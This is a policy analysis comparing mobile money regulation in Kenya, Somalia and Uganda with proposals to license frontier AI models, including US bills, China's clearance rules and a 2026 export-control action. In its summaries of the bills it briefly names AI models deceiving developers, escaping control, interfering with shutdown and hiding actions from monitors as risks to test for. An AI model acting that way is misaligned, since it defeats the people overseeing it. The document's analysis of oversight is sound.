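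Bateman, Duvendack and Loubere went much further in *Is fin-tech the new panacea for poverty alleviation and local development?* (2019), calling the claims "extremely problematic". Their six objections vary widely in quality.

The critics' weakest objection, that the study had no control group, is wrong. Households whose access to agents grew little served as the comparison, so a change in the national economy would have affected both groups. A stronger objection is that agents open where customers are richer, so wealth may bring agents instead of the reverse. Suri and Jack anticipated this by comparing households within the same area and using only agent growth up to 2010, which they found did not track earlier living standards. Some doubt remains because agents within an area may still cluster around the market, where a woman inclined toward business would want to live anyway.

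Bateman and colleagues also criticize the study for ignoring failed businesses, and cite a survey in which almost 46 per cent of small Kenyan firms closed within a year. But Suri and Jack measured household consumption in 2014, at least four years after the agents arrived, so a woman whose stall had failed would still be in the data unless she had moved away. That is a real possibility, since the sample shrank from 3,000 households to 1,608, partly because the researchers dropped Nairobi.

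Their best argument is displacement. If a woman near the new agents opens a stall, she may take some of her customers from existing stallholders. Suppose she gains 10 shillings a day and a trader in an area with few agents loses 10. Comparing the two areas would show a difference of 20 shillings, even though the net gain is zero. If the trader also lives near the new agents, her gain and the trader's loss cancel out and the estimate is sound. Nobody knows which case is more common, and the study did not measure it.

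The objection about debt also has some merit. Phone loans had been available through M-Pesa since late 2012, so loans may have funded part of the consumption in the 2014 survey. Suri and Jack found that savings rose with access to agents, but Bateman and colleagues fault them for not weighing debts against those savings.

The other two objections are about who benefits. The first is that M-Pesa helps people with prosperous relatives more than people without, which is true because the insurance depends on relatives sending money. The second is that Safaricom's profits, about 620 million dollars in 2019, went mostly to foreigners. But by the critics' own account Kenya's government owned 35 per cent of the company, so a good part of the dividends stayed in the country. Large profits are also compatible with a fall in poverty, whoever receives them.

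Suri and Jack do not appear to have replied to this critique. Before the poverty study, Jack, Suri and colleagues (2012) debated whether M-Pesa left the poor behind. Jack and Suri accepted that phones were unlikely to be a cure-all but said that harm to the poor was "not borne out in the data". Their argument did not address the critique's points about displacement or debt.

Bateman and colleagues are right to question the funding of the research on M-Pesa's effects, though they call any influence on the results a matter of conjecture. FSD Kenya and the Gates Foundation both helped pay for the research, and both promote digital finance. The Gates Foundation also helped fund Alinaghi's replication, which made it less independent than it could have been.

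The evidence that M-Pesa cushioned families against setbacks is therefore strong, but the figure of 194,000 households is too fragile to use as a measure of the harm from a refusal. Even the stronger result needs care when applied to Nigeria. About half of the Kenyan households surveyed had suffered a setback in the previous six months, though these were bad years, with election violence and then a drought. At that rate, a family would have had about ten six-month periods with a setback in the ten years between Nigeria's framework and its first approvals for phone companies. Mobile money would have helped only the families that used it and had someone to send them money. The ban left those families without that help, and unlike the Kenyans whose relatives got threatening texts, they had no particular event to complain about.

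## Somalia and Uganda: mobile money with few conditions

Nigeria's central bank kept phone companies from running mobile money for about ten years. Somalia's central bank could hardly have enforced such a ban, because the government collapsed in 1991. The bank then issued no banknotes for decades, and the IMF estimated that almost all the shilling notes in use were counterfeit. People did much of their business in US dollars, but dollar notes are awkward for small purchases, so phone companies offered dollar accounts. Iazzolino and Stremlau's *War, Peace and the Circulation of Mobile Money across the Somali Territories* recounts how the business thrived for a decade without state regulation.

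Somalia therefore left mobile money unregulated, setting no conditions and requiring no reports. Uganda's policy was closer to Kenya's, but the Ugandan central bank addressed its letters of no objection to the commercial banks behind each service instead of to the phone companies.

### Most Somali adults, and an unlikely total

Two in five Somali adults had a mobile money account in 2014, according to a report published by GFMD, an intergovernmental forum on migration. The best later evidence comes from a survey for the World Bank, reported in Altai Consulting's *Mobile Money Ecosystem in Somalia* (2017). The survey ran throughout 2016, according to the World Bank's *A game changer*. It found that 73 per cent of Somalis over 16 used mobile money, with rates of 83 per cent in towns, 72 per cent in camps for displaced people and 55 per cent in the countryside. Only about 15 per cent had a bank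 account. The survey left out nomads and people in areas too dangerous to visit, so the national share of mobile money users was probably lower.

The services were free to customers because the phone companies ran them to keep subscribers. Staff in the companies' own branches handled the cash, whereas M-Pesa relied on independent shopkeepers. A shopper could pay a stallholder by typing a short code, the stallholder's number and the price. About 63 per cent of users left incoming money in the account and spent it gradually, much as people elsewhere use a current account.

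A different company dominated each region: Hormuud in the south and centre, Golis in Puntland, and Telesom in Somaliland, the self-governing north-west. The three had connected their services to one another but not to those of smaller rivals.

Altai also estimated that Somalis made 155 million mobile money transactions a month, worth 2.7 billion dollars. This estimate is hard to believe, although the Central Bank of Somalia (2021) repeated it four years later, and so did CIO Africa's *Hormuud Telecom receives GSMA re-certification*. Salaries and aid payments made up 30 per cent of the value, which would be about 810 million dollars a month, or 9.7 billion a year, while the whole economy produced about 7 billion a year. Altai's totals also have 400 million dollars more entering the system each month than leaving it, which would have increased customers' balances each year by about two-thirds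 of national output.

The estimated share of people using mobile money is more reliable than the estimated value of payments, since most people know whether they use it. Even if the true value of payments was only a quarter of the estimate, a year's payments would still have exceeded the country's output.

### No rule that the money had to be there

The World Bank's *Somalia Economic Update* (2018) warned that customers had no guarantee of turning their mobile money back into cash. No rule required the phone companies to keep customers' money in a trust account or any other bank account. A company could have issued mobile money without receiving cash for it, or put the cash into risky investments, and the World Bank observed that the temptation to do so grew as balances grew.

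This is evidence only that a rule was missing. The companies may have held every dollar, but no official was comparing the two totals, so customers had to trust that the money was there. Many were uneasy about this, and one user told Altai's researchers, "This is a fear we keep in our hearts." Although 93 per cent of subscribers were satisfied with mobile money, Somalis considered it less safe than banks or traditional money transfer firms.

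Identity checks were also weak. Agents in Puntland and the south told the researchers that customers needed no identity document to open an account, while agents in Somaliland had begun to ask for one. Altai warned that launderers could open many accounts and that the armed group al-Shabaab could use the system to finance attacks, though it presented these as risks rather than measured losses.

A more ordinary problem was sending money to a mistyped number. Hormuud's service, EVC Plus, showed the sender only the recipient's number, with no name to check. One user complained that recovering a mistaken payment could take two days, by which time the recipient might have withdrawn the money and switched off the phone.

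Strict identity checks would have excluded many people, because fewer than half of Somalis owned any identity document. Altai therefore recommended requirements that varied with the account, so that people without documents could still open one.

### Licences after a decade

According to the World Bank, a 2012 law let the central bank supervise banks and money transfer firms but gave it no jurisdiction over other financial services. The World Bank recommended introducing rules in four phases, starting with those that protect customers' money, because a sudden change could disrupt payments that most people depended on.

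The central bank followed much of this advice. The Central Bank of Somalia's *Mobile Money Regulations 2020 (Amended 2021)* (2020) gave existing companies thirty days to make themselves known, six months to apply for a licence and twenty-four months to comply fully. This was provisional tolerance with a deadline, but it came ten years late. The regulations cite powers in another Act from 2012, so the central bank may have had the authority for years. It had begun by licensing banks and transfer firms, and too few staff may have delayed it more than any lack of legal powers.

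The regulations require a company to:

- hold at least 2 million dollars of capital;
- keep customers' money in commercial banks, equal at all times to the electronic value it has issued;
- report any shortfall immediately;
- give officials live, read-only access to its systems;
- connect its service with those of its competitors.

These rules are stricter in some respects than Kenya's 2014 rules. Providers must report both the cash balance and the electronic value in circulation each month, while Kenya's standard form omits the second figure. Providers must also connect with competitors, though the central bank may phase in this requirement.

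An applicant can get a licence before meeting all of these requirements. It swears an oath and lists which required documents it has and which it lacks. The central bank can grant the licence first and check the documents later. It can also accept a plan to meet any outstanding rules within two years. This process is closer to registration than to the World Bank's standard, under which a supervisor must be satisfied on every point before granting a licence.

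Hormuud received the first licence on 27 February 2021. By then EVC Plus had about 3 million users among the company's 3.6 million subscribers, according to Reuters' *Somalia issues its first mobile money licence to Hormuud Telecom*. The central bank's announcement gave no figure for how much of the electronic value Hormuud backed with bank deposits.

Enforcement took longer than licensing. *Somalia's Financial Sector* (Central Bank of Somalia, May 2023) still listed inadequate identity checks and poorly connected payment services among the sector's problems. Every operator had a licence by August 2025, according to *Reforming Somalia's banking sector amid crisis and opportunity* (African Business, 2025). Zawya's article of the same title adds that parliament was still considering a payments Act. The Central Bank's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) reports six licensed operators, a new requirement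 to show a national identity card when opening an account, and an instant payment system that mobile money companies were gradually joining.

### What happens to customers when an operator fails

Greenacre (2020), in *New Thinking for Institutional Distress of Mobile Money Firms*, used contracts and regulations from Kenya and more than a dozen other countries to work out how a mobile money company's failure would affect its customers, because he had no failed company to study.

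The company might have spent its customers' money on something it cannot sell quickly, such as a phone mast, and be unable to pay those who want cash. If it goes bankrupt, its lenders and suppliers might claim a share of the customers' money, so that someone with 100 dollars in her account gets back only 50. No court had settled where mobile money customers would rank among a company's creditors. Even if the money is intact, the bankruptcy could freeze it. A bankruptcy in Kenya takes four and a half years on average, based on a medium-sized hotel business.

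A trust can keep the money away from creditors, but it does not prevent the delay. It may also fail in court if the company has mixed customers' money with its own. Greenacre found that many countries require a trust without specifying its terms or who will monitor it. He doubts that customers could enforce one themselves, because most have little experience of formal finance or trusts, many live in scattered rural areas, and the courts may be slow and costly. He suggests that a public body should enforce the trust for them.

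Somalia's regulations require companies to keep customers' money in a separate account but do not create a trust. Greenacre concludes that similar requirements in countries whose civil-law systems generally do not recognise trusts appear to have little or no legal effect, unless another legal device puts the money beyond creditors' reach. He does not discuss Somalia, but customers there also have reason to doubt that the requirement protects their money.

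The usual tools for rescuing banks work poorly for mobile money. Deposit insurance pays depositors when a bank fails, up to a limit, which in Kenya was 100,000 shillings. The law treated the pooled account as having one depositor, so that limit applied to the combined money of millions of M-Pesa customers. Kenya and Nigeria have since extended the insurance to each customer behind the pool, which helps if the bank fails but not if the phone company does. Emergency loans from a central bank suit a bank whose own loans are sound but slow to turn into cash. A mobile money company that has kept all its customers' money in the bank should not need an emergency loan, and a company that has lost the money probably could not repay one.

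Greenacre argues that if a mobile money provider failed, delayed payments would damage the economy more than customers' losses would. Kenya's cap on balances limits what each customer can lose, though a poor family might still lose most of its savings. But M-Pesa handled 16 million transactions a day in 2018, and a six-hour breakdown that December held up payments worth roughly 4 billion shillings. He therefore suggests quickly moving customers' accounts to a healthy company, much as the American deposit insurer transfers the accounts of a failed bank.

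That plan needs a healthy company big enough to take them, and in southern Somalia, where Hormuud has a virtual monopoly, there may be none. Somalia's regulations require a failing company to stop its service and send the money and customer records to the central bank on the same day. The central bank can then appoint someone to pay each customer a proportionate share of what is left. This shares the loss fairly, but shutting down the service would immediately stop payments in places where many people no longer carry cash.

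Uganda had a mild version of this experience in 2016, when its government shut down mobile money for several days. Greenacre cites anecdotal reports that people across the country could not pay school fees or electricity and water bills, and that many withdrew their money afterwards.

### Uganda's letters and two thefts

When Uganda's phone companies started mobile money in 2009, the country had no payments law. The Bank of Uganda, the central bank, sent its letters of no objection to the commercial banks that held the customers' money in pooled accounts. Because it already supervised those banks, it had firm control over the accounts but much less over the phone companies' staff and software.

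Around 2011, employees of MTN Uganda, the largest provider, stole from its mobile money system. Press accounts vary but commonly put the loss at about 10 billion Ugandan shillings, or 3 to 4 million dollars. The thieves reportedly took it from an account where MTN held money from failed or misdirected transfers. MTN, rather than its customers, appears to have borne the loss.

If that explanation is right, comparing the pooled account with the electronic value might not have exposed the theft. The table shows two cases with invented figures. In the first, an employee moves 500 out of the holding account to a friend, who cashes it out with an agent, who then redeems the value at the bank. In the second, the employee creates 500 of new value with no deposit behind it.

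| | Owed to customers | Electronic value | Pooled account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before any theft | 8,000 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Employee empties the holding account | 8,000 | 7,500 | 7,500 |
| Employee creates new value, not yet cashed out | 8,000 | 8,500 | 8,000 |

The comparison reveals the invented value but not the theft from the holding account, because that theft lowers both totals together. Catching it requires checking the holding account against a list of unresolved transfers. A rule that no employee may act alone to move money out of the account would make the theft harder. A letter to a commercial bank was a poor way to impose such controls on a phone company.

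The other theft took place outside the banks and the phone companies. In October 2020 hackers broke into Pegasus Technologies, an aggregator, a firm that passes payments between banks and mobile money services. They ordered payments to mobile money accounts and had accomplices withdraw the cash. The press estimated the loss at about 11 billion shillings, or about 3 million dollars. MTN, Airtel and Stanbic Bank suspended transfers between banks and mobile money accounts and told customers that their balances were unaffected, which implies that the companies would cover the loss.

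It is unclear how soon the Bank of Uganda learned of either theft. Its letters had it oversee through commercial banks the systems from which the money disappeared, so it relied on companies to report thefts they had good reason to keep quiet.

The National Payment Systems Act had come into force only the month before the breach. It requires a central bank licence to run a payment system or issue electronic money, makes phone companies move mobile money into a separate subsidiary, and protects customers' money in trust accounts. The breach therefore did not prompt the Act, and it is not fair evidence against licensing because the central bank had barely begun to apply the new law.

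### Were the safeguards unnecessary?

In Uganda, a supervised bank held the money, but regulators had no direct authority over the phone companies and their suppliers. Somalia lacked nearly all safeguards, including a rule that operators back customers' balances with real money, regular reports to the regulator, consistent identity checks and a plan for a failed operator. Yet the only large known thefts described here happened in Uganda, and Somalia's system kept growing.

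That is weak evidence that Somalia could do without safeguards. Suppose its system had a 5 per cent chance of collapsing each year, a risk most people would consider reckless for something that three-quarters of adults use. It would still have a 60 per cent chance of surviving ten years. Comparison with other countries does not help much either, because Greenacre knew of no failed operator in countries with either strict or loose rules. Thefts in Somalia could also have gone unreported, since no regulator was collecting reports.

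Luck may be only part of the explanation. The Somali companies earned their money from phone subscribers, who would have left if they had lost their dollars. Altai credits much of the companies' success to local ownership and the social and business networks behind it. Customers also withdrew cash often, so a company that ran short would soon have faced angry customers. But under these pressures a company mostly has to meet ordinary daily withdrawals, which it could do for years without holding all its customers' money.

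The case for waiting is strongest for identity checks, which could have shut out more than half the population if required before most people had documents. It is weakest for full backing, because a monthly report of two totals would have been little work for Hormuud, although it would have protected nobody until the central bank had staff to check it.

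## Proposals to license frontier AI models

Once Somalia's central bank had the staff, it could check a phone company by comparing two totals. Officials licensing a frontier model would have the harder task of judging whether the public can safely use something that almost nobody outside the developer has tried. Several people proposed such licences in 2023. The bills now before the United States Congress would not require them, while China has required official clearance for public chatbots since August 2023.

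### From licences to compulsory testing

The 2023 proposals came partly from the industry. In May, Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told a Senate subcommittee that a new agency should license AI above a certain level of capability and be able to revoke licences. In July, Anderljung and colleagues, some of whom worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, published *Frontier AI Regulation*. *Frontier AI Regulation* proposed safety standards that would have developers assess a model's risks before release, let outsiders examine it, and monitor it after release. To enforce the standards, a government could require licences or let a supervisory body punish violations.

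In September the subcommittee's leaders, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published a short framework. Under it, an independent body would license companies that made sophisticated general-purpose models, such as GPT-4. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release and reporting harmful incidents.

Two years later the same senators introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* in the U.S. Congress. It would make testing compulsory but would not create a licence. Two House bills followed in July 2026, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026) and the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026). All three bills have sponsors from both parties.

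| | Risk Evaluation Act | FRONTIER Act | AI Kill Switch Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must comply | Anyone who builds, owns or substantially modifies a covered model | Developers, with heavier duties for bigger companies | Companies that earn at least $500 million a year from covered AI and offer it as an online service |
| Trigger | Over 10^26 operations in training | Over 10^26 operations in training | Computing worth over $100 million |
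| Duty before release | Join government testing; hand over code, data and the model on request | Publish a report on the model; large developers also register | None, but the company must be able to shut the system down |
| Who decides | Energy Department tests but does not approve | Commerce Secretary can stop a model | Homeland Security Secretary can stop a model after an incident |
| Deadline for officials | None | 30 days, if the developer asks for a hearing | 5 days, if the company objects |
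| Expiry | Programme ends after 7 years | Orders lapse after 45 or 90 days | None for orders |
| Daily fine | At least $1 million | Up to $1 million, or $10 million for defying an order | Up to $2 million, or $20 million for defying an order |

### Tests that no model can fail

Under the Risk Evaluation Act, a developer's duties would begin when it takes steps to start a training run. The Energy Department could demand the code, the training data and the weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model). A developer that refused could not give anyone outside the company access to the model. The department's testers would estimate how likely the model was to deceive its developers, escape their control or help an enemy build weapons. They would also estimate the likelihood of a "significant erosion" of healthy labour markets, which is hard to measure in a laboratory.

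The developer would receive a report on the results but would not need any particular result to release its model. If the department told a company that its model helps people make nerve gas, the company could still release the model the next day without breaking this law.

The bill also sets no limit on how long the testing may take and doesn't define how much a developer must do to have taken part sufficiently. If the tests took eight months, a company's lawyers might well advise it to hold back the model until they finished, since the fine starts at 1 million dollars a day. The bill could then delay a release as a licence would, but through uncertainty rather than an official's decision.

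Within 360 days, the department would have to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight, including recommendations on licensing. This makes the bill a form of test and learn. It improves on Kenya's 2007 letter by setting dates for the plan and for the end of the programme. Congress could still ignore the plan, much as Kenya's Parliament left the payments bill waiting for years.

The programme would also need skilled staff, and Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), a blog post on the bill, notes that the bill provides no new funding. The post calls the bill "a de facto regulatory scheme" and predicts that it would certainly grow into active regulation. That prediction is reasonable, because the programme must propose its own successor.

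The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee the day it was introduced, and Legisletter's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) lists no later action. A broader draft from the Office of Sen. Blackburn has a chapter with nearly the same section headings, so the idea could also advance as part of another bill.

### A licence for the examiner

The FRONTIER Act would license the organisations that examine AI developers, while large developers would have to register rather than obtain a licence. A developer counts as large if it has spent at least 1 billion dollars on AI over three years. It would file its name, addresses, owners and contacts each year, pay a fee, and face a fine of 10,000 dollars a day if it worked on a frontier model without registering. It would also have to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow the plan, and hire an auditor to check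 that it did.

The largest developers, those with at least $10 billion in AI spending and over $5 billion in revenue in that period, would also have to hire a licensed verifier. At least every six months, the verifier would report to the company and the Commerce Department at the same time. It could recommend changes but could not block a release. If it found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. Kenya's officials also relied on outside experts in 2006, but nobody had checked those experts' independence in this way.

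Verifiers would have to decide whether a model's expected benefits outweigh the expected loss from a catastrophe. Suppose a model's expected benefits are worth 20 billion dollars and the catastrophe would cost 1 trillion. If the catastrophe has a 1 per cent chance of happening, the expected loss is 10 billion and the model passes. At 3 per cent, the expected loss is 30 billion and it fails. Nobody can yet measure such probabilities precisely enough to tell 1 per cent from 3.

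The Commerce Department would not make that estimate itself, but it could license a verifier only after finding the verifier's methods adequate, so officials would still need to know what a good test looks like. The bill would protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe unless they had committed wilful misconduct. Few firms might take the work without this protection, but it would leave a careless verifier with little to fear except losing its licence.

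The bill went to two House committees on 23 July 2026, the latest action listed in LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It turns one part of a much broader earlier draft into a separate bill, according to the Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. It would also override state laws on the same subjects, and the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) names the laws of California, New York and Illinois as the targets.

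### Stopping a model already in use

Both House bills let companies release a model without permission and give officials power to stop it later.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could suspend a model that presented an imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage, in one incident. This power would extend to models that a company uses only internally. The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on preliminary evidence. The company would have 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary would have to rule within 30 days and show adequate evidence for the order. A provisional order would lapse after at most 45 days. A final order would lapse after 90 days unless the Secretary made a new finding based on current facts.

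Under this bill's time limits, the company can put its model back into use when officials are slow or unsure, whereas an ordinary licence keeps the model off the market until somebody approves it. People who think a mistaken release could be catastrophic will prefer the licence, but Nigeria's ten-year ban on phone companies shows how much harm an unreviewed refusal can do.

The bill would also make this procedure the only lawful way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model because of an imminent catastrophe. An administration could still try to restrict a model on other grounds, as one did in June 2026 using export controls.

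The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Homeland Security Secretary act only after an incident. Unintended behaviour by a model counts as an incident if it kills at least 10 people or does at least $100 million in damage. Some behaviour counts even if it harms no one, such as a model interfering with its own shutdown or hiding its actions from monitors. The definition also includes a model pursuing a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which could cover many ordinary malfunctions.

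The most useful feature of Reps. Lieu and Moran's bill is its list of steps short of shutting a model down. Homeland Security would have to consider requiring companies to be able to slow a model down, disable one of its capabilities or move customers to an earlier version. The Office of Rep. Lieu's *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026) similarly describes a duty to be able to slow or stop models, to "throttle, suspend, or shut them down". Kenya's central bank, by contrast, cannot suspend M-Pesa without halting every transfer.

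In September 2026, senators were negotiating another bill, which might let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm (Reuters, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks*, 2026). *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes an additional power to block unsafe models. That power would amount to a licence only if companies had to wait for the government's answer before every release.

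Hawley has also pursued a bill that would make companies liable for attacks by their AI agents. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) notes that his calls for regulation put him at odds with much of the Republican Party and the White House, which makes a strict federal licence unlikely for now.

### Clearance in China

China's *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services* took effect on 15 August 2023. They apply to services offered to the public in mainland China and exempt organisations that develop AI without offering it to that public. A company whose service could influence public opinion or mobilise people must complete a security assessment and file its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator.

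China's requirement for AI models is formally a filing. Loesel (2026), in *Washington Doesn't Need Beijing's AI Playbook*, argues that it became a licence as regulators began to withhold approval until a model satisfied them on safety and ideology. China's 2022 rules for recommendation algorithms had let companies file shortly after launching a service, whereas the state could now refuse a model before launch. Loesel writes for a free-market think tank and opposes any such system in the United States, but the account of this change is sound.

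A February 2024 technical standard lists 31 risks the company must test for, including content that undermines the state, discrimination, and violations of trade secrets or privacy. The company writes at least 2,000 test questions, asks the model at least 1,000 of them, and needs acceptable answers to 90 per cent of those it asks. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions and may refuse no more than 5 per cent of a sample of permitted ones. The company can run these tests itself or hire someone to do it. It sends the results to the regulator's provincial office, and officials can run their own tests before the national regulator clears the service.

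The regulator had cleared 302 services by the end of 2024, 238 of them that year, and 346 by the end of March 2025. Apps built on a cleared model go through a lighter local registration. The wait was longest at the start. Baidu, the search company, presented its chatbot Ernie Bot in March 2023 and opened it to the general public at the end of August. Safaricom waited about as long for its letter, though the regulator may not have been the only reason for Baidu's delay.

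China's system therefore shows that officials can review hundreds of AI services without halting the industry. The review is feasible largely because the government has decided in advance which answers are wrong. But the system shows little about whether officials could keep a dangerous model off the market. With a 90 per cent pass mark, a service can give 100 unacceptable answers in 1,000 and still pass. That error rate may be good enough for rude or politically awkward replies, but it would be far too high for instructions on making a biological weapon.

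### Whether officials could judge a model

Critics of an American licence can point out that no agency has a test for danger as clear as China's test for forbidden content. An imperfect test would also cause many mistaken refusals if dangerous models are rare. Suppose 2 models in 100 are dangerous, and a test catches both but wrongly flags a tenth of the safe ones. If officials refused every flagged model, they would refuse about 12, of which about 10 would be safe.

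That may still be the right policy if the two dangerous models could kill thousands of people. But officials would have to defend many refusals that looked foolish afterwards, and a government under pressure from companies would be tempted to loosen the test until it caught very little.

Supporters of licensing can answer that officials learn by testing. Loesel reports that since 2024 Anthropic and OpenAI have let the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation test their models before release, and that many other leading developers agreed to do so in May 2026. Loesel sees this testing as a reason not to create a licence. The testing also resembles what happened in Kenya, where officials learned how M-Pesa worked before they had clear powers over it.

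However, a company can withdraw from voluntary testing when it most dislikes the results. The objection about capacity is therefore strong against a licence that officials can refuse today, but much weaker against the compulsory testing in the Risk Evaluation Act, provided Congress pays for the testers.

### Whether a licence would protect the biggest companies

When Altman called for licensing in 2023, many people suspected that OpenAI wanted to keep out competitors. A licence has fixed costs, which take up a larger share of a small company's budget. If an application cost 20 million dollars, it would take 0.2 per cent of a 10-billion-dollar budget but 20 per cent of a 100-million-dollar one.

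Altman later changed his position and told senators in May 2025 that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous. This counts somewhat against the suspicion, but a leading company may have concluded that delays would hurt it more than competition would.

The risk depends on the details of each bill. The FRONTIER Act limits its expensive duties to companies with very large budgets. A smaller company that trains a frontier model would mainly have to publish a report on it and disclose serious incidents. The Risk Evaluation Act does not exempt small companies. It covers anyone who substantially modifies a covered model for commercial use, so a start-up that adapts a published model could face the same minimum fine as Google.

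Safaricom's dominance shows that a market without licences does not always stay open. A licence could even help smaller companies if its conditions limited what the market leader may do to them, but none of the three bills includes such conditions.

### Thresholds that drift

All three bills identify models by the computing used to train them, a measure that becomes less reliable as methods improve. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given ability every year, a model that takes 4 × 10^26 operations to train today would take 10^26 in two years. It would then no longer exceed the threshold, though it could do the same harm.

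The Risk Evaluation Act would make its definition of covered models hard to update, because any new definition from the Energy Department would take effect only if Congress passed another law. The FRONTIER Act would let officials raise its thresholds but never lower them. They could exempt developers as large training runs became routine, but they could not extend the law to a small model that turned out to be dangerous.

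The number of operations needed to reach the AI Kill Switch Act's $100 million threshold rises automatically as computing gets cheaper. But Homeland Security would have to update the definitions every year and could tighten them, which makes this the best of the three designs.

A rough threshold is still useful at the start, because a developer knows its computing budget before it trains a model. Ball and Ramakrishnan's test based on company spending avoids much of the drift, and the FRONTIER Act adopts a version of it for its heavier duties. The spending test would miss a small company that made a dangerous model cheaply.

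### Weights that nobody can take back

M-Pesa ran on Safaricom's systems, so the central bank could always give orders to one company. But once a developer publishes an AI model's weights, anyone can copy them and run the model on their own computers. A regulator's decision before release matters most for these models because no later order can reach every copy.

The AI Kill Switch Act applies only to companies that offer their AI as an online service, so it would not cover a company that only published weights. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Commerce Secretary could forbid a planned publication of weights if the risk was imminent. After publication, an order would bind the developer and anyone who knowingly acted with the developer, but not others who had a copy of the weights. The Risk Evaluation Act treats publishing weights as a release, so the developer would have to test the model first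 but could then publish the weights regardless of the results.

An American licence could do little to stop foreign companies from publishing weights abroad, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Moonshot AI also develop frontier models. Refusing to license an American model achieves little if people can already download an equally capable foreign one. The case for requiring a licence is therefore strongest when a developer wants to publish the weights of a model much more capable than any that people can already download. It is much weaker when the model stays on the developer's computers, because officials can order changes later.

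### What American law allows

*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025), a legal analysis by two researchers at organisations concerned with AI risk, argues that an American agency could not simply create a licence. Under the major questions doctrine, American courts expect Congress to authorise an agency clearly before it takes control of a matter of great economic and political importance. Kenya's central bank also had doubtful authority, but it used its letter to permit a mobile money service, and nobody challenged it in court. An AI company that lost months of revenue because it was refused a licence would have good reason to sue.

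The First Amendment to the US Constitution poses a further difficulty because it restricts prior restraints, which are rules that block speech before it is made or published. Mark and Scher discuss Daniel Bernstein, who objected to an export law that required a licence to publish an encryption program he wrote in the 1990s. A federal district court agreed that the program's source code was a form of speech. The case left no binding precedent, and courts have since considered how much a piece of software expresses ideas and how much it simply performs a function. Mark and Scher expect courts to protect a model's algorithms but probably not its weights, which a release licence would mainly control.

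They conclude that courts would probably accept a licence even if models count as speech, as long as the procedure is fair. They worry more about speed, because the technology could change before the normal federal process produces rules. The FRONTIER Act gives officials 180 days to write its main rules, which is quick for a federal agency but long enough for developers to release new models.

Fair procedure also protects against political abuse. Loesel warns that an administration could begin by asking for safeguards against cyberweapons and later demand to know why a model disagrees with federal policy. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, an article from the Center for American Progress, a liberal think tank, raises the same concern but concludes that Congress should consider a temporary power to restrict models, with compulsory disclosure, court review and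 possibly a way for Congress to overrule the president. This approach is better if governments will intervene anyway, because a written power is easier to challenge than an informal request.

The Supreme Court set the requirements for a fair procedure in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about a state board that approved films. The censor must decide within a short, fixed time and must prove that the film is unprotected, and a court must be able to rule promptly. If judges applied this standard to AI models, the Risk Evaluation Act would be vulnerable because it sets no deadline for testing. The FRONTIER Act has deadlines and puts the burden of proof on the government, but it lets courts hear only constitutional claims until there is a final order, which could take up to 45 days. The AI Kill Switch Act lets a company go to an appeals court within 60 days, but if it lost, its model could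 stay shut down indefinitely. Congress could fix that by borrowing the FRONTIER Act's rule that an order lapses after 90 days without a new finding.

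## The United States in 2026: government consent without a licensing law

Congress had passed none of these bills by June 2026, when the Commerce Department forced Anthropic to withdraw two frontier models from all customers worldwide. Over the following months, the administration asked OpenAI to hold back a release, completed a testing framework that it has not published, and collected safety pledges from the leaders of six companies. Developers now have good reason to seek the government's permission before releasing a model, although no American law requires it.

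### An order that disclaimed licensing

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos, a model strikingly good at finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. The White House prepared an order to set up voluntary reporting of advanced models. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* reports that President Donald Trump then delayed it because he did not want to endanger the American lead over China. The original plan reportedly gave the government 90 days with a new model. Just Security's *AI 'Regulation' in the Chokepoint State* reports that cutting this to 30 days did much to win over a sceptical industry.

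Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave agencies 60 days to design a voluntary framework together with AI developers. It was to work as follows:

1. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the government's electronic intelligence service, decides whether a model is a "covered frontier model". The decision rests on classified benchmarks of the model's hacking ability.
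2. The developer can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access.

The order counts the 30 days back from a model's release to trusted partners, though press reports often describe them as a head start on the public. The order sets no date for a public release. Just Security points out that a model could in principle stay with the government and a few partners indefinitely, though the framework is voluntary, so the developer would have to agree.

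The benchmarks also test only for hacking ability, so a model that was mediocre at hacking but could help someone make a biological weapon might never count as covered.

The order states that nothing in its section on frontier models authorises a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". The Center for American Progress calls the administration's later actions a stark contradiction of this clause. They contradicted its spirit more than its text, because the clause limits only what officials may do under that section, and the Commerce Department acted ten days later under a different law.

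### Eighteen days without Fable 5

On 12 June, the department sent Anthropic a letter. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company had to cut off every foreign national from Fable 5 and Mythos 5, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models for everyone within hours. The law professor Rozenshtein describes the directive in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026) as the first use of export controls to restrict access to an AI model.

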